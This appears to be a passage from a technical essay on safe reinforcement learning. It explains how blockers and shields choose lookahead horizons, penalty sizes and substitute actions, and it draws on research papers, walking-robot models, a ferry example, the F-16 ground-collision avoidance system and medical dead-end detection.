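A fixed lookahead is enough only if every unrecoverable state leads to catastrophe within some fixed number of steps, whatever the agent does. Otherwise, for any lookahead, there is some unrecoverable state from which the agent can survive longer, and the blocker will let the agent enter it.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) makes this condition an explicit assumption and calls the number H*. The engineer lists the unsafe states, such as a collision, but doesn't have to say which other states are unrecoverable, since that would require knowing how the system behaves. The paper's example is also a car, and it points out that the time the car needs to stop completely is an upper limit on how far ahead it has to plan.

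The lookahead has to be at least one step longer than H*, because the proposed action takes the first step. For the five-state spaceship, H* is 1, so the blocker needs to look at least two steps ahead to keep the ship out of state 4. In the gas turbine example, damage comes at most four steps after the point of no return, so the blocker needs to look at least five steps ahead.

For a small system, the builder can calculate how far ahead the blocker needs to look. Looking H steps ahead produces the same vetoes as running the backward procedure from the catastrophe set for H − 1 rounds. Once a round removes nothing, a longer lookahead can't change any veto. H* is the number of rounds that removed something.

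If the blocker has to predict while the system is running, looking further ahead also takes more computation. With the turbine's three actions, there are 243 possible sequences over five steps and about 3.5 billion over twenty.

### Dead ends longer than the lookahead

Kalisiak and van de Panne (2004), in *Approximate Safety Enforcement Using Computed Viability Envelopes*, built a system that lets a person steer a simulated vehicle and intervenes only when necessary. They begin with the obvious design, which overrides the person's input if it leads to failure within a given time. They object that the vehicle can still drive into a dead end, because whatever time the designer picks, a longer dead end is possible. Suppose a car that can't stop reaches a passage too narrow to turn around in, with a wall 30 seconds from the entrance. A blocker that looks 10 seconds ahead lets the car in and first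 intervenes 20 seconds later, when no safe action remains.

They compute the boundary of the recoverable states in advance, calling it the viability envelope, and predict when the car would cross it rather than when it would crash. The entrance to the dead end is then on the boundary, so even a short lookahead is enough to keep the car out.

Kalisiak and van de Panne look more than one step ahead because single-step corrections are harsh. For a car at 20 m/s, a blocker that waits until the last possible moment has to brake at the full 8 m/s², while one that starts 45 metres away needs only 4.4 m/s². They argue that a longer lookahead can do no worse, because the blocker can always fall back on the late, harsh correction.

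They also avoid simulating every possible input sequence by assuming that the input stays constant over the lookahead. With three possible inputs and twenty steps, they simulate three sequences, or 60 steps in total, instead of billions of sequences. However, some states can be saved only by changing the input partway, for example by steering left and then right, and the method misses these solutions. If no constant input keeps the vehicle outside the boundary, their system applies the one that keeps it outside longest. They approximate the boundary from sample points, so the usual limit on the number of variables applies here too.

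The case against any finite lookahead is strongest when other things are moving. Fraichard (2007), in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, proposes three rules for robots: take into account the robot's own dynamics, take into account how other objects will move, and reason over an infinite length of time. The second rule alone makes the car's lookahead longer. Suppose another vehicle is coming down the lane towards it at 10 m/s. The car now has to stop and then reverse until it is going backwards at 10 m/s. Fraichard's formula for the necessary distance is

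(v + w)²/(2b),

where v is the car's speed, w the other vehicle's speed and b the maximum acceleration or deceleration. This gives 56.25 metres, and the manoeuvre takes 30/8 = 3.75 seconds. A blocker with the 2.5-second lookahead that was enough for the stationary obstacle makes its first veto at 50 metres. The car has just come to rest when the other vehicle hits it at 10 m/s.

The third rule matters because the delay before the collision may have no upper limit. Suppose the oncoming vehicle travels at 21 m/s and the car can reverse at no more than 20 m/s. If the lane never widens, a collision is inevitable from any distance. The car can postpone it for 15 minutes if the vehicle starts a kilometre away, and for longer if it starts further away, so H* doesn't exist. Fraichard concludes that lengthening the lookahead doesn't solve the problem in general, but he allows two exceptions. Among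 stationary obstacles, the lookahead only needs to cover the robot's stopping time. If the robot is heading for a goal where it will be safe, the lookahead only needs to cover the time it takes to get there.

Fraichard then checked robots that had been working among people for some time. MAid, an automated wheelchair, was tested in the concourse of Ulm's main station and at a trade fair in Hanover. Its method rules out speeds and directions that would lead to a collision, but in practice it accepts them if the collision is further off than a chosen time, which breaks the third rule. The tour-guide robots in several museums broke the second rule by treating moving people as stationary. None of these robots had any noticeable collision problem. Fraichard conjectures, admitting that the idea is provocative, that the people around the robots avoided them, and that collisions could have happened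 among blind people. He doesn't test this, but it is a good reason not to treat a clean record as evidence that a lookahead is long enough.

### The lookahead hidden in a penalty

Instead of building a blocker, some designers penalize the agent for catastrophes and let it learn to avoid them. This method has no explicit lookahead, but reinforcement learning usually discounts future rewards, multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly less than 1. With γ = 0.99, a penalty 10 steps away counts for 90 per cent of its value and one 500 steps away for 0.7 per cent. Even a severe penalty may therefore have little influence on a decision that causes a catastrophe much later.

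Thomas and colleagues work out how large the penalty C has to be by comparing two actions. Their environment is deterministic, and every reward lies between r_min and r_max. Once the agent enters an unsafe state, it stays there forever and receives −C at every step.

An unsafe action leads to an unsafe state within H* steps. At best the agent collects r_max at every step until then, and −C at every step afterwards. Adding up the discounted rewards gives at most

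[r_max(1 − γ^H*) − Cγ^H*]/(1 − γ).

After a safe action, the agent can still stay safe forever. At worst, it receives r_min at every step, for a discounted total of r_min/(1 − γ).

The safe action is certain to be worth more if the first total is smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − γ and solving for C gives

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H* − r_max.

For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is:

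| Steps to catastrophe, H* | Necessary C per step |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 1.7 |
| 500 | 151 |
| 1,000 | about 23,000 |

Choosing C therefore also means choosing a lookahead. With C = 1, the penalties add up to as much reward as the agent could ever get, but they are guaranteed to be enough only if the catastrophe comes within 68 steps. For a catastrophe 500 steps away, even C = 100 can fail. If the doomed route gives a reward of 1 per step until the catastrophe and the safe route gives none, the doomed route is worth about 34 in total, counting the penalties, so an agent that maximises reward takes it.

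The figures are for the worst case, and a smaller penalty may work if the safe route also has a high reward. The derivation also has a small counting error, because the assumption counts H* from the unrecoverable state while the proof counts it from the action that leads there. A careful designer would therefore use H* + 1, which raises the first term of the bound by 1 per cent when γ = 0.99.

Massiani and colleagues prove a more general result. They call a value function safe if every controller that is optimal for it avoids failure whenever possible and does the task as well as any safe controller could. If the time to failure from unrecoverable states is at most T, every penalty above some finite size produces a safe value function. Raising the penalty lowers the value of unrecoverable states, but does not change the value of a recoverable state once the best controller from there never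 fails. A large enough penalty therefore gives every unrecoverable state a lower value than every recoverable one, so the agent has no incentive to enter an unrecoverable state.

In continuous time, a penalty is sufficient if it is larger than

p* = (Rτ − v)e^(T/τ) − Rτ.

R is the highest reward available in unrecoverable states, v is the lowest value of any recoverable state under safe control, and τ is the time over which the agent discounts the future. A discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to a τ of about 99.5 steps. For rewards between 0 and 1, with v at its lowest possible value of 0, the formula gives a penalty of about 10.5 for T = 10 and about 15,000 for T = 500. Massiani and colleagues apply this penalty once, whereas Thomas and colleagues apply C at every step forever. The discounted sum of C is about 10.6 for T = 10 and 15,100 for T = 500, close to the single penalties.

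The exponential depends on the ratio of T to τ, so a more short-sighted agent needs a larger penalty. With H* = 100, the necessary C is 1.7 if γ is 0.99 and about 38,000 if γ is 0.9. Any larger penalty also works in theory, but Massiani and colleagues note that a very large one may lead to poor exploration and numerical trouble. When Thomas and colleagues fixed C at larger values, their agents broke the safety rules much less often but learned the task more slowly.

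These results also assume an agent that has learned perfectly, but the Atari agents that Saunders and colleagues trained with penalties and no vetoes never stopped causing catastrophes.

### Where the bound on time to failure breaks down

Both proofs need an upper limit on the time to failure, and Massiani and colleagues observe that smooth mathematical models often have none. The continuous version of the spaceship is an example, because it sinks very slowly just below the point where full thrust balances gravity. Its speed there is about 0.63 times its distance from that point, so starting ten times closer adds about 3.7 units of time before the crash. The ship can start as close as we like, so strictly speaking no fixed lookahead is enough.

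The consequences are milder than for a dead end. The states that a given lookahead misses form a thin band just beyond the boundary, which a small safety margin would cover. Every extra 3.7 units of lookahead makes the band ten times thinner. Massiani and colleagues also say that such unlimited times to failure often don't match observations of real systems, even when the model is otherwise accurate.

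Penalties also work poorly if the designer accepts a small risk of failure. Massiani and colleagues give an example with two actions, one that is safe and earns nothing and one that earns a reward and then fails. The accepted risk allows the agent to choose the second action 10 per cent of the time. With a penalty below 10, the best agent always fails, and with a penalty above 10, it never does. At exactly 10, both actions are equally good for the agent, so the penalty doesn't keep it to 10 per cent.

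Thomas and colleagues sketch, but do not test, an extension to random outcomes. They call an action irrecoverable if it leaves at least a probability p of an eventual violation even with the best behaviour afterwards. They assume such an action leads to a violation within H steps with probability at least q. Their penalty formula works only if qγ^H is greater than p, but they also note that q can't be greater than p, so the condition never holds. A designer who tolerates some risk therefore needs a method other than the penalty bound.

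### Longer predictions are less accurate

Prediction errors limit how far ahead the blocker can usefully look. A learned model makes a small error at each step and then uses its own output as the input for the next one. Suppose a model overestimates the growth of the turbine's humming by 2 per cent per step. The prediction is 10 per cent too high after 5 steps, 22 per cent after 10 steps, and 2.7 times the true value after 50. A blocker that relied on it would make needless vetoes, and if the model underestimated the growth by the same amount, the blocker would miss real dangers. The error per step may also increase, because the predicted states may be unlike anything in the training data.

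Thomas and colleagues designed their algorithm, Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization, around this problem. It uses predictions to train the agent and doesn't check actions at run time, so it isn't a blocker, but it faces the same choice of length. The algorithm repeats the following steps:

1. The agent acts in the environment for one episode, and the algorithm stores what happened.
2. The algorithm trains several neural networks on all the stored data to predict the next state and reward.
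3. It sets C from the bound, using the highest and lowest rewards so far.
4. Starting from stored states, it predicts H steps of the agent's behaviour, choosing one of the networks at random for each step.
5. It trains the agent on a mixture of 10 per cent real and 90 per cent predicted experience, in which unsafe states carry the penalty.

Since every prediction starts from a state the agent has really visited, errors accumulate over only H steps.

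The researchers tested it on four simulated robots (a hopper, a cheetah, an ant and a humanoid) that earned rewards for moving forward. A violation meant falling over or, for the cheetah, touching the ground with its head. They tried H = 5 and H = 10, found 10 slightly better and used it throughout. Ideally H would exceed H*, but they did not know H* for these robots. They write that a larger H is more likely to exceed it but also gives errors more opportunity to accumulate.

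The algorithm earned at least as much reward as four methods that learn without a predictive model, with far fewer violations. Without the penalty, it learned about as quickly but committed more violations. The paper reports these results as graphs, averaged over five runs. They are good evidence that short predictions combined with a penalty reduce violations in robots that fall quickly. But the researchers compared only two prediction lengths and the difference was slight, so the results are weak evidence for choosing 10 steps in any other system.

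One response to prediction error is to predict a range of outcomes instead of a single one. Thomas and colleagues prove a safety result for a model that outputs a set of possible next states, as long as the true one is always in the set. The agent values each action by its worst case. If some action's worst-case value is at least what the agent would get by staying safe and earning the minimum reward forever, then the agent's preferred action is safe. This condition is plausible near states the agent has already visited, but further away the sets have to be large and there may be no action that meets it. In their experiments, the researchers averaged the predictions because using the worst case was too cautious and hindered exploration, so the proof doesn't cover the algorithm they tested.

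In a later article, Fraichard describes models that treat every position an obstacle could reach as possibly occupied. A pedestrian who can move at 2 m/s might be anywhere within 2 metres after one second and within 20 metres after ten, an area a hundred times as large. With a long enough lookahead, a road vehicle has no safe option left, like the drone with a neighbouring aircraft that may fly in any way. The designer can instead assign probabilities to the positions, but can then only minimise the risk. In that article Fraichard no longer asks for an infinite lookahead and speaks of "an appropriate time horizon".

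He suggests guaranteeing only that the vehicle will be at rest if a collision happens. For the car at 20 m/s, this brings the necessary lookahead back to the 2.5 seconds it takes to stop, however fast the oncoming vehicle is. In the earlier example, the blocker with a 2.5-second lookahead met this standard when the oncoming vehicle hit the stationary car. The passengers could still be hurt, but if every moving object followed the same rule, there would be no collisions. A builder whose model is reliable for only a few seconds can likewise choose a guarantee that needs only those few seconds of prediction to check. Another option is to require the prediction to end in a state already known to be safe.

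### Walking robots need about two steps

Researchers have measured the necessary lookahead most directly in simple models of walking. Zaytsev and Ruina (2013), in *Controllability and viability*, modelled a walker as a single mass at the hip on two weightless legs. At each step, the walker chooses where to put its foot and how hard to push off. They computed two series of sets:

- Vₙ contains the states from which the walker can take n steps without falling.
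- Cₙ contains the states from which it can reach a target speed in at most n steps.

The two series approach the boundary from opposite sides. Vₙ shrinks as n grows, so a blocker that checks only for a fall within n steps may allow a doomed state. Cₙ grows with n, so a blocker that requires the walker to reach the target within n steps may veto a state that the walker could have saved in a few more steps. A short lookahead is therefore safe with the second check, though it vetoes more states than necessary.

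In this model the two series end up at the same set, so a walker that can avoid falling can also reach the target. Two steps covered most of what was possible in any number of steps, and all of it when the researchers set a minimum step duration to represent the limits of real legs. They concluded that a walking controller doesn't need to plan more than two steps ahead.

*Two steps is enough* (Zaytsev, Hasaneini and Ruina, 2015) later narrowed the claim slightly, finding that it holds for most target and starting speeds if the motors are realistically strong. *The Boundaries of Walking Stability* (2018) reached a similar conclusion using a second simple model as well.

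The reason emerges from Koolen (2011), in *Capturability-Based Analysis and Control of Legged Locomotion*, a thesis that uses a related model. At any moment, there is one point on the ground where the walker could place its foot and come to rest. Until the walker takes a step, this point moves away from its standing foot, and the further away it is, the faster it moves. The largest distance from which the walker can still stop in N steps is

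d_N = (d_(N−1) + l) × q, with d₀ = 0 and q = e^(−ωΔt).

Here l is the longest possible step, Δt the shortest time between steps, and ω a rate that depends on gravity and the height of the centre of mass. Each additional step adds q times as much distance as the one before. For a person, Koolen estimates a longest step of 0.7 metres, a shortest time between steps of 0.3 seconds and a centre of mass 0.95 metres high, which makes q about 0.38. One step gives 62 per cent of the distance possible with unlimited steps, two steps 85 per cent, three steps 94 per cent and four steps 98 per cent. These figures assume that the foot is a single point. With a 20-centimetre foot, two steps give about 90 per cent.

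The two-step lookahead depends on how long a step takes compared with how fast the walker falls. If the walker could step every 0.03 seconds, the same formula would require 20 steps to reach 85 per cent of its limit. The lookahead is 0.6 seconds in both cases, so a builder cannot reuse the number of steps in a system that makes decisions at a different rate.

The models also leave out a lot. Zaytsev and Ruina assumed perfect sensing and no disturbances, and they say their result doesn't apply to walkers without motors. Koolen left terrain with areas where the foot must not land to future research. If a path of stepping stones ends in the middle of a pond, looking two steps ahead wouldn't keep a walker from starting down it.

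### Harm that arrives late

The walking result doesn't apply to systems in which harm is slow. A fall takes a few tenths of a second, so a walker that can't recover hits the ground almost at once. In other systems, a doomed state may look normal for hours. Suppose a blocker supervises a drug pump, making a decision every second, and one excessive dose does irreversible damage that kills the patient a day later. A blocker that predicts only whether the patient will still be alive needs a lookahead of more than 86,400 steps. A penalty with γ = 0.99 would instead require a C with 378 digits. Predicting the patient's condition a day ahead, one second at a time, would also accumulate errors at every step.

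With hourly decisions and the same γ, the necessary C falls to 0.27, because the day between dose and death is then only 24 steps. But the pump could give the fatal dose between two decisions. The designer can avoid this by keeping decisions a second apart and discounting by 1 per cent per hour instead of per second. The agent then has to learn to connect a dose with a death tens of thousands of steps later.

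The better option is usually to shorten the delay by enlarging the catastrophe set. If the designer counts the excessive dose as a catastrophe, the blocker only has to look as far ahead as the dose, which may be a single step. This amounts to running the backward procedure by hand, using medical knowledge of which doses are fatal. The same change would fix a classifier that learns only from the last few seconds before each accident, since its training labels also have a built-in lookahead. This approach works only when somebody already knows what causes the delayed harm and the blocker can observe that cause.

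## Checking for a way back and choosing the substitute action

A blocker can avoid computing the full boundary if its builder supplies a backup plan and a set of end states that are safe forever. It allows an action only if the backup plan, starting from the state the action leads to, would reach one of those end states without entering the catastrophe set.

Suppose an autopilot steers a small ferry across a river above a weir. The boat's top speed through the water is 3 metres per second. The current runs at 2 metres per second, except within 20 metres of the weir, where it is faster than the boat, so that is the point of no return. A row of mooring buoys crosses the river 80 metres above the weir, and a moored boat is safe. The backup plan is to head straight upstream at full speed, gaining 10 metres every 10 seconds, and tie up at a buoy. The autopilot picks a new heading every 10 seconds,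 and the blocker simulates up to six steps of the backup plan.

The boat is 50 metres from the weir, and the autopilot proposes to head straight across. The current would carry the boat to 30 metres from the weir. From there the backup plan reaches the buoys in five steps, so the blocker allows the action. Ten seconds later the autopilot proposes the same heading again, which would leave the boat 10 metres from the weir. When the blocker simulates the backup plan from there, the boat goes over the weir, so the blocker vetoes the action. The blocker makes both decisions without working out where the point of no return is.

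### Why a finite check gives safety without end

Let S be the set of end states, and let R contain every state from which the backup plan reaches S within N steps while avoiding the catastrophe set. For the ferry, S is the row of buoys, N is 6, and R is every position from the buoys down to 20 metres above the weir. If the system is in R now, it will still be in R after the next step, whatever the agent proposes:

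- If the blocker allows the proposed action, the next state is in R, because that is what the blocker checked.
- If the blocker vetoes it, the system takes the first step of the backup plan instead. The plan needed at most N steps to reach S and now needs at most N − 1, so the next state is in R. If the system was already in S, the plan keeps it there.

By induction, a system that starts in R stays in R for ever, and R contains no catastrophes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) proves this for systems whose behaviour is known exactly and involves no chance. The guarantee lasts for ever only if someone shows once, in advance, that the backup plan can hold the system in S indefinitely. Each later check then only has to show that the backup plan can bring the system to S.

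The check takes time proportional to N, while the time for a grid calculation grows exponentially with the number of variables. Bastani points out that the blocker can safely treat a check that runs out of time as a failed one, because the next step of the backup plan is already known to be safe.

### Recoverable states that the check rejects

Bastani calls the states in R "recoverable", but they are only the states that this particular plan can save within N steps. Others may have a way out that the blocker doesn't know about. In the ferry example R happens to reach all the way to the point of no return, but small changes would shrink it:

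- If the blocker simulated only four steps, it would reject every position less than 40 metres from the weir, since the boat couldn't reach the buoys in time.
- If the backup plan ran the engine at 2.5 metres per second, the boat would gain only 5 metres per step, and six steps would be enough only from 50 metres or more.

Enlarging S has the opposite effect. A ferry with unlimited fuel could hold its position against the current indefinitely. If the builder counted holding position as a safe end state, the blocker would accept every position from 20 metres up without simulating anything.

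All these errors are needless vetoes, as long as the simulation is accurate and S is safe. A stopped car, for example, belongs in S only if nothing else will drive into it. Looking less far ahead therefore only makes this blocker stricter, whereas with the fixed lookahead of the previous section it lets the agent into doomed states.

### Model predictive shielding on a cart-pole

Bastani's method, model predictive shielding, also includes a procedure for building the backup plan. He tested it on the cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a cart moves left and right to balance a pole hinged on top. The agent had to move the cart slowly to the right while keeping the pole within 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees) of upright.

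The natural end state is a motionless cart with the pole upright, but the slightest disturbance would topple the pole. Bastani therefore uses a standard linear controller that pushes the cart back towards rest, together with a function J(x) that measures how far the state x is from rest. He then looks for the largest number c such that, whenever J(x) is at most c,

J(next state) ≤ J(x), and the pole is within its limit.

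Under this controller, a state with J at most c can only lead to another such state, so these states make up S. The calculation covers only states near rest, so it takes far less computation than finding the whole viability kernel. It requires equations in polynomial form, and Bastani used an approximation for the cart-pole, so the proof doesn't strictly cover his experiment.

Outside S, the backup plan is a neural network trained to bring the cart to rest, starting from states the main agent had reached at random moments. Nobody has to prove anything about this network, because if it handles a state badly, the simulation fails and the blocker vetoes the action that would have led there.

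Bastani trained the agent on runs of 200 steps. On runs of that length, the agent without a blocker always kept the pole within its limit and travelled further than the agent with one. On runs of 1,000 steps, the agent without a blocker still travelled well, but the pole was beyond its limit almost all the time. With the blocker, the pole stayed within its limit throughout. A third version had the balancing controller but no network to bring the cart back to S. It was equally safe but hardly moved, because the blocker could never let it leave S.

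### Four kinds of substitute

Doing nothing after a veto is safe only if the system stays safe when left alone. The cart-pole does not. If the cart is left where it is, a one-metre pole at rest with a lean of 0.05 radians, the most that Bastani allowed at the start of training runs, passes the 0.15-radian limit in about half a second.

The ferry was 30 metres from the weir when the blocker vetoed a course straight across. Over the next 10 seconds, the choices work out as follows:

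| Substitute | What the boat does | Distance from the weir afterwards | Progress across |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | switches off the engine and drifts | 10 m, unrecoverable | none |
| Fixed fallback | heads straight upstream | 40 m | none |
| Nearest safe action | turns 19° upstream of the proposed course | 20 m | 28 m |
| Best safe action | turns 42° upstream and holds its line | 30 m | 22 m |

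The fixed fallback is the first step of the backup plan. The proof guarantees that this step is available, but the fallback takes no account of the task. Suppose the landing stage is directly opposite, 45 metres away, and the autopilot keeps proposing to go straight across. The blocker repeatedly sends the boat upstream, and the crossing takes 45 seconds.

The nearest safe action is the permitted action that differs least from the proposed one. To find it, the blocker needs a way to measure the difference between two actions, but no knowledge of the task. This substitute keeps most of what the agent wanted, but it tends to leave the system on the edge of R. The boat ends up exactly 20 metres from the weir, where a slightly stronger current than expected would be fatal. It then has to go back upstream to the landing stage, so the crossing takes about 24 seconds even with perfect steering from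 then on. With the best safe action the crossing takes 20 seconds, but to find that action the blocker has to know where the boat is going and compare the alternatives.

A blocker can combine these options by searching for a better action, checking it the same way it checks the agent's proposal, and using the backup plan if the search finds nothing.

### Planning the substitute action

Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built such a blocker. When the agent's proposal fails the check, a planner searches for a sequence of actions a₀ to aₙ that maximises

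R₀ + γR₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Rₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ),

where Rᵢ is the reward at step i, γ the discount factor, and Q the agent's own learned estimate of the reward still to come from the last state onwards. Every state in the sequence has to pass the backup-plan check. The blocker takes the first action and plans again at the next step if necessary. If the planner finds nothing, the blocker uses the backup plan, so the induction proof still applies.

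During training, the agent receives a penalty for each proposal that fails the check and also learns from the planner's replacement. This gives it experience of going around obstacles, whereas the fixed fallback would only have shown it how to stop.

The researchers compared this with ordinary model predictive shielding on 13 simulated tasks. Five had a fixed environment, and neither blocker had to intervene in any of them after training. The other eight had moving obstacles. In the hardest, the goal was inside two thick rotating walls, each with a single opening, and the agent had to time its passage through the openings.

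Banerjee and colleagues report that the dynamic version intervened 76 per cent less often than the ordinary version over the eight moving tasks, about 21 times per episode against about 90. (Their text gives averages of 24.7 and 124.1, which would be an 80 per cent reduction.) The reduction ranged from 27 per cent on one task to 94 per cent on another. Both versions guarantee safety in these simulations, so the reduction measures how much less the dynamic version interfered with the agent. With the ordinary version's fixed fallback, interventions often increased during training, because the agent learned to head straight for the goal and kept running into the walls. In one version of the hardest task, most runs with the fixed fallback never got past the first wall, and the agent earned −0.9 on average, against 13.0 with the dynamic version.

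Banerjee and colleagues also prove a bound on what they call recovery regret. This is the reward lost by taking the blocker's action instead of the best possible one, averaged over the states the agent visits and counted as zero wherever the blocker doesn't step in. With a planner that looks n steps ahead and tries m samples, the loss at any one state is at most

2Bγⁿ + εₘ,

where B is the largest error in the estimate Q and εₘ is the planner's shortfall from the best plan, which vanishes as m grows. The bound therefore falls exponentially with n, but the rate depends on γ. If γ is 0.99, planning five steps ahead lowers the first term by only 5 per cent, and halving it takes 69 steps. The number of possible plans also grows exponentially with n. In practice, improving Q is likely to help more than looking further ahead. The experiments fit this, since a planner looking nine steps ahead learned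 faster than one looking five steps ahead but ended up no better. Looking one step ahead didn't work.

The proof also has a gap. The planner may only pass through states from which the backup plan can recover, but the theorem compares it with an optimum that has no such restriction. If the best route passes through states from which the backup plan can't recover, some regret remains no matter how far ahead the planner looks.

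The method needs an exact simulation of the environment with no randomness. Planning took 0.4 seconds per step in unoptimised code, so a blocker that must respond faster has to use the fixed fallback or a quicker search.

### When the blocker has to learn the simulation

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) replaces the exact simulation with a model learned from the agent's experience. The model uses Gaussian processes, a statistical method that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. For each future step, the blocker predicts a region of states instead of a single state, and the region is larger where there is little data. The blocker allows an action only if all the regions lie within the safety limits and the last one lies entirely within S.

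The induction proof still works, except that each step now has a small probability that the way back fails. The probability of ever failing is at most the sum of these probabilities. With a risk of 1 in 10,000 per step, the bound over 1,000 steps is 10 per cent. For a guarantee over unlimited time, the permitted risk per step has to shrink fast enough that the sum stays small.

The researchers tested the method on ten simulated tasks, with five runs each. At the end of training it had no violations on any task, and on seven it earned the highest or joint highest reward among the methods with no violations. The rival model predictive shields had an advantage because they used exact simulations without noise. However, the guarantee assumes that the model's uncertainty estimates are accurate, and early in training they weren't, so some violations occurred. The builder also has to supply S and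 a simple backup controller before learning starts, which takes some prior knowledge of the system.

In the test on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns rewards for staying upright and for moving forward, the blocker intervened at all 1,000 steps. The robot scored 1,000, the full reward for staying upright, but did not move forward. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that the method's practical performance depends on the quality of the backup controller and the size of S. A builder should therefore count interventions as well as violations, because a blocker can avoid every violation by never letting the agent act.

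### The F-16 that pulls itself up

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in service on the F-16 fighter since 2014, is a blocker of this kind. Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented or have lost consciousness in a hard turn. Between 1992 and 2004 the US Air Force had 34 such F-16 crashes, with 24 deaths, according to an engineer quoted in *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012). Earlier systems warned the pilot, but an unconscious pilot can't respond, so the warning was in effect a veto followed by "do nothing". Auto GCAS takes control of the aircraft instead.

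The backup plan is a single manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls upright and pulls up at about 5 g, five times the force of gravity, until it is clear of the ground. The computer continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a terrain profile from an onboard elevation database. When the predicted path touches the profile, the autopilot begins the manoeuvre, which the pilot can cancel at any time.

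An early form of this rule appears in a patent by Bice, Howard and Skoog (1990), *Aircraft ground collision avoidance and autorecovery systems device*. It calculates how much height a recovery would lose from the aircraft's present state. For a pull-up at constant speed v from a dive at angle θ, with a pull of n times gravity g, that loss is

(v²/g) × ln[(n − cos θ)/(n − 1)].

At 250 metres per second and 5 g, this gives about 210 metres for a 30-degree dive. If rolling upright takes one second, the aircraft loses another 125 metres first, so it must start recovering at least 335 metres above flat ground. In a 60-degree dive the total is about 970 metres. A blocker with a fixed minimum height of 335 metres would let the steeper dive end in a crash, while one set at 970 metres would make low flying impossible.

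*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists the system's first design priority as doing no harm to the pilot or aircraft, the second as not impeding the mission, and the third as avoiding the ground. This order makes sense because pilots can switch the system off, and it can't prevent a crash when it is off.

To find out when an intervention would be a nuisance, the developers had pilots fly towards terrain and pull up when they reached their own limit of comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. The "nuisance budget" is the time between when an automatic recovery stops being a nuisance and when a full-strength recovery would only just clear the ground. The system has to intervene within that time, which must also cover any allowance for errors. Earlier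 designs had measured nuisance by height above the ground, but Lyons and colleagues found that a time limit suits all aircraft, because the strength of the recovery already reflects what each aircraft can do. They don't give the limit in seconds.

The priorities also determine what happens when the system is unsure. Bastani's blocker uses the backup plan if it can't finish its check. Auto GCAS instead switches itself off, for instance if it can't verify which way up the aircraft is, as the FAA VAIL Project explains in *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a page about open-source versions of the system. A hard pull in the wrong direction could fly the aircraft into the ground, and the pilot is usually competent. The right default depends on whether the agent or the backup plan is more likely to be wrong. Bastani's proof treats the backup plan as certain to work and assumes nothing about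 the agent, which is reasonable for a newly trained neural network but not for a fighter pilot.

Slower aircraft can't climb as steeply, so a system with only one upward manoeuvre would intervene too early near hills. Their systems therefore have at least three escape paths, a straight climb and a climbing turn to each side. *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)* describes versions with three and five paths. The system waits until every path leads to a collision, with a time margin for safety, and then flies the one with the longest time to impact. Each additional path can only enlarge R, so the system can wait longer before it intervenes. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Certification Roadmap* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) reports few nuisance interventions in a trial of an automatic system for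 light aircraft, but the trial covered only 53 flights and 61 hours.

The F-16 system was designed to prevent about 98 per cent of crashes of this type. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* credits it with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots since 2014. In 2012 the programme forecast that it would save 14 aircraft and 10 people over the remaining life of the F-16. *Point Of Recovery*, in *Airman* magazine, describes a student who had lost consciousness and was less than four seconds from impact when the aircraft rolled upright and climbed. According to the FAA VAIL Project, no F-16 with the system has crashed in this way in more than eight years, though its page is not an accident record.

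There is less evidence on nuisance interventions. A pilot writing on the website Fighter Sweep reports three in 1,000 hours of flying by his unit. He also mentions many early complaints from pilots making strafing runs, in which they dive at a target on the ground and pull up late. He says the system intervenes when they fly the run too slowly and too low, or too fast and too steeply, but not when they fly it correctly.

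## Learning the boundary from data when there is no model

The methods in the last three sections need a model of the system, a simulation or a backup plan. Often a builder has only a log of the states a system went through, the actions somebody took and how each run ended. A program trained on this log to predict catastrophe from the current state estimates the risk under the recorded behaviour. A state is lost only if even the best possible behaviour from there would lead to catastrophe, so a high predicted risk is not enough to classify it as lost.

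At step 7, the gas turbine from the first section can be saved only by cutting the fuel at once. Suppose a plant's log contains 100 visits to this state. On 80 of them the operator held or raised the fuel, and the turbine was damaged soon afterwards. On the other 20 the operator cut the fuel and the turbine survived. A program that learns to predict damage from this log will estimate the state's risk at 80 per cent, so the blocker will treat it as lost, even though the risk is zero if the operator cuts the fuel.

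A blocker that wrongly labels step 7 unrecoverable will also give that label to any earlier state from which every action leads to step 7 or a worse state, so it may veto safe operation. The harm can be greater when people act on the prediction, because a doctor who believes a patient is beyond saving may stop trying.

The remedy is to estimate the outcome of each action separately and to assume that the agent will choose the best one at every later step. For the turbine, we would compare the 20 fuel cuts with the 80 other decisions instead of averaging them all. This method works only if somebody tried the best action. If all 100 operators had raised the fuel, no calculation from the log could show whether a cut could have saved the turbine.

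### Dead-end discovery

Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, applied this remedy to hospital records. Doctors in intensive care can't try out treatments just to see what happens, so the records are too thin to show which treatment is best. The researchers argue the records may still be enough to show which ones to avoid. They call an unrecoverable state a dead-end, meaning the patient will die whatever treatment follows.

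The method learns two undiscounted value functions from the same records. Q_D is learned with a reward of −1 when a patient dies and 0 otherwise, and Q_R with a reward of +1 when a patient recovers and 0 otherwise.

Q_D(s, a) is the expected total reward after giving treatment a in state s, if every later treatment is the best available. The total is −1 for a patient who dies and 0 for one who doesn't, so −Q_D(s, a) is the lowest probability of death achievable after treatment a. The actual probability may be higher, since later treatments may not be the best.

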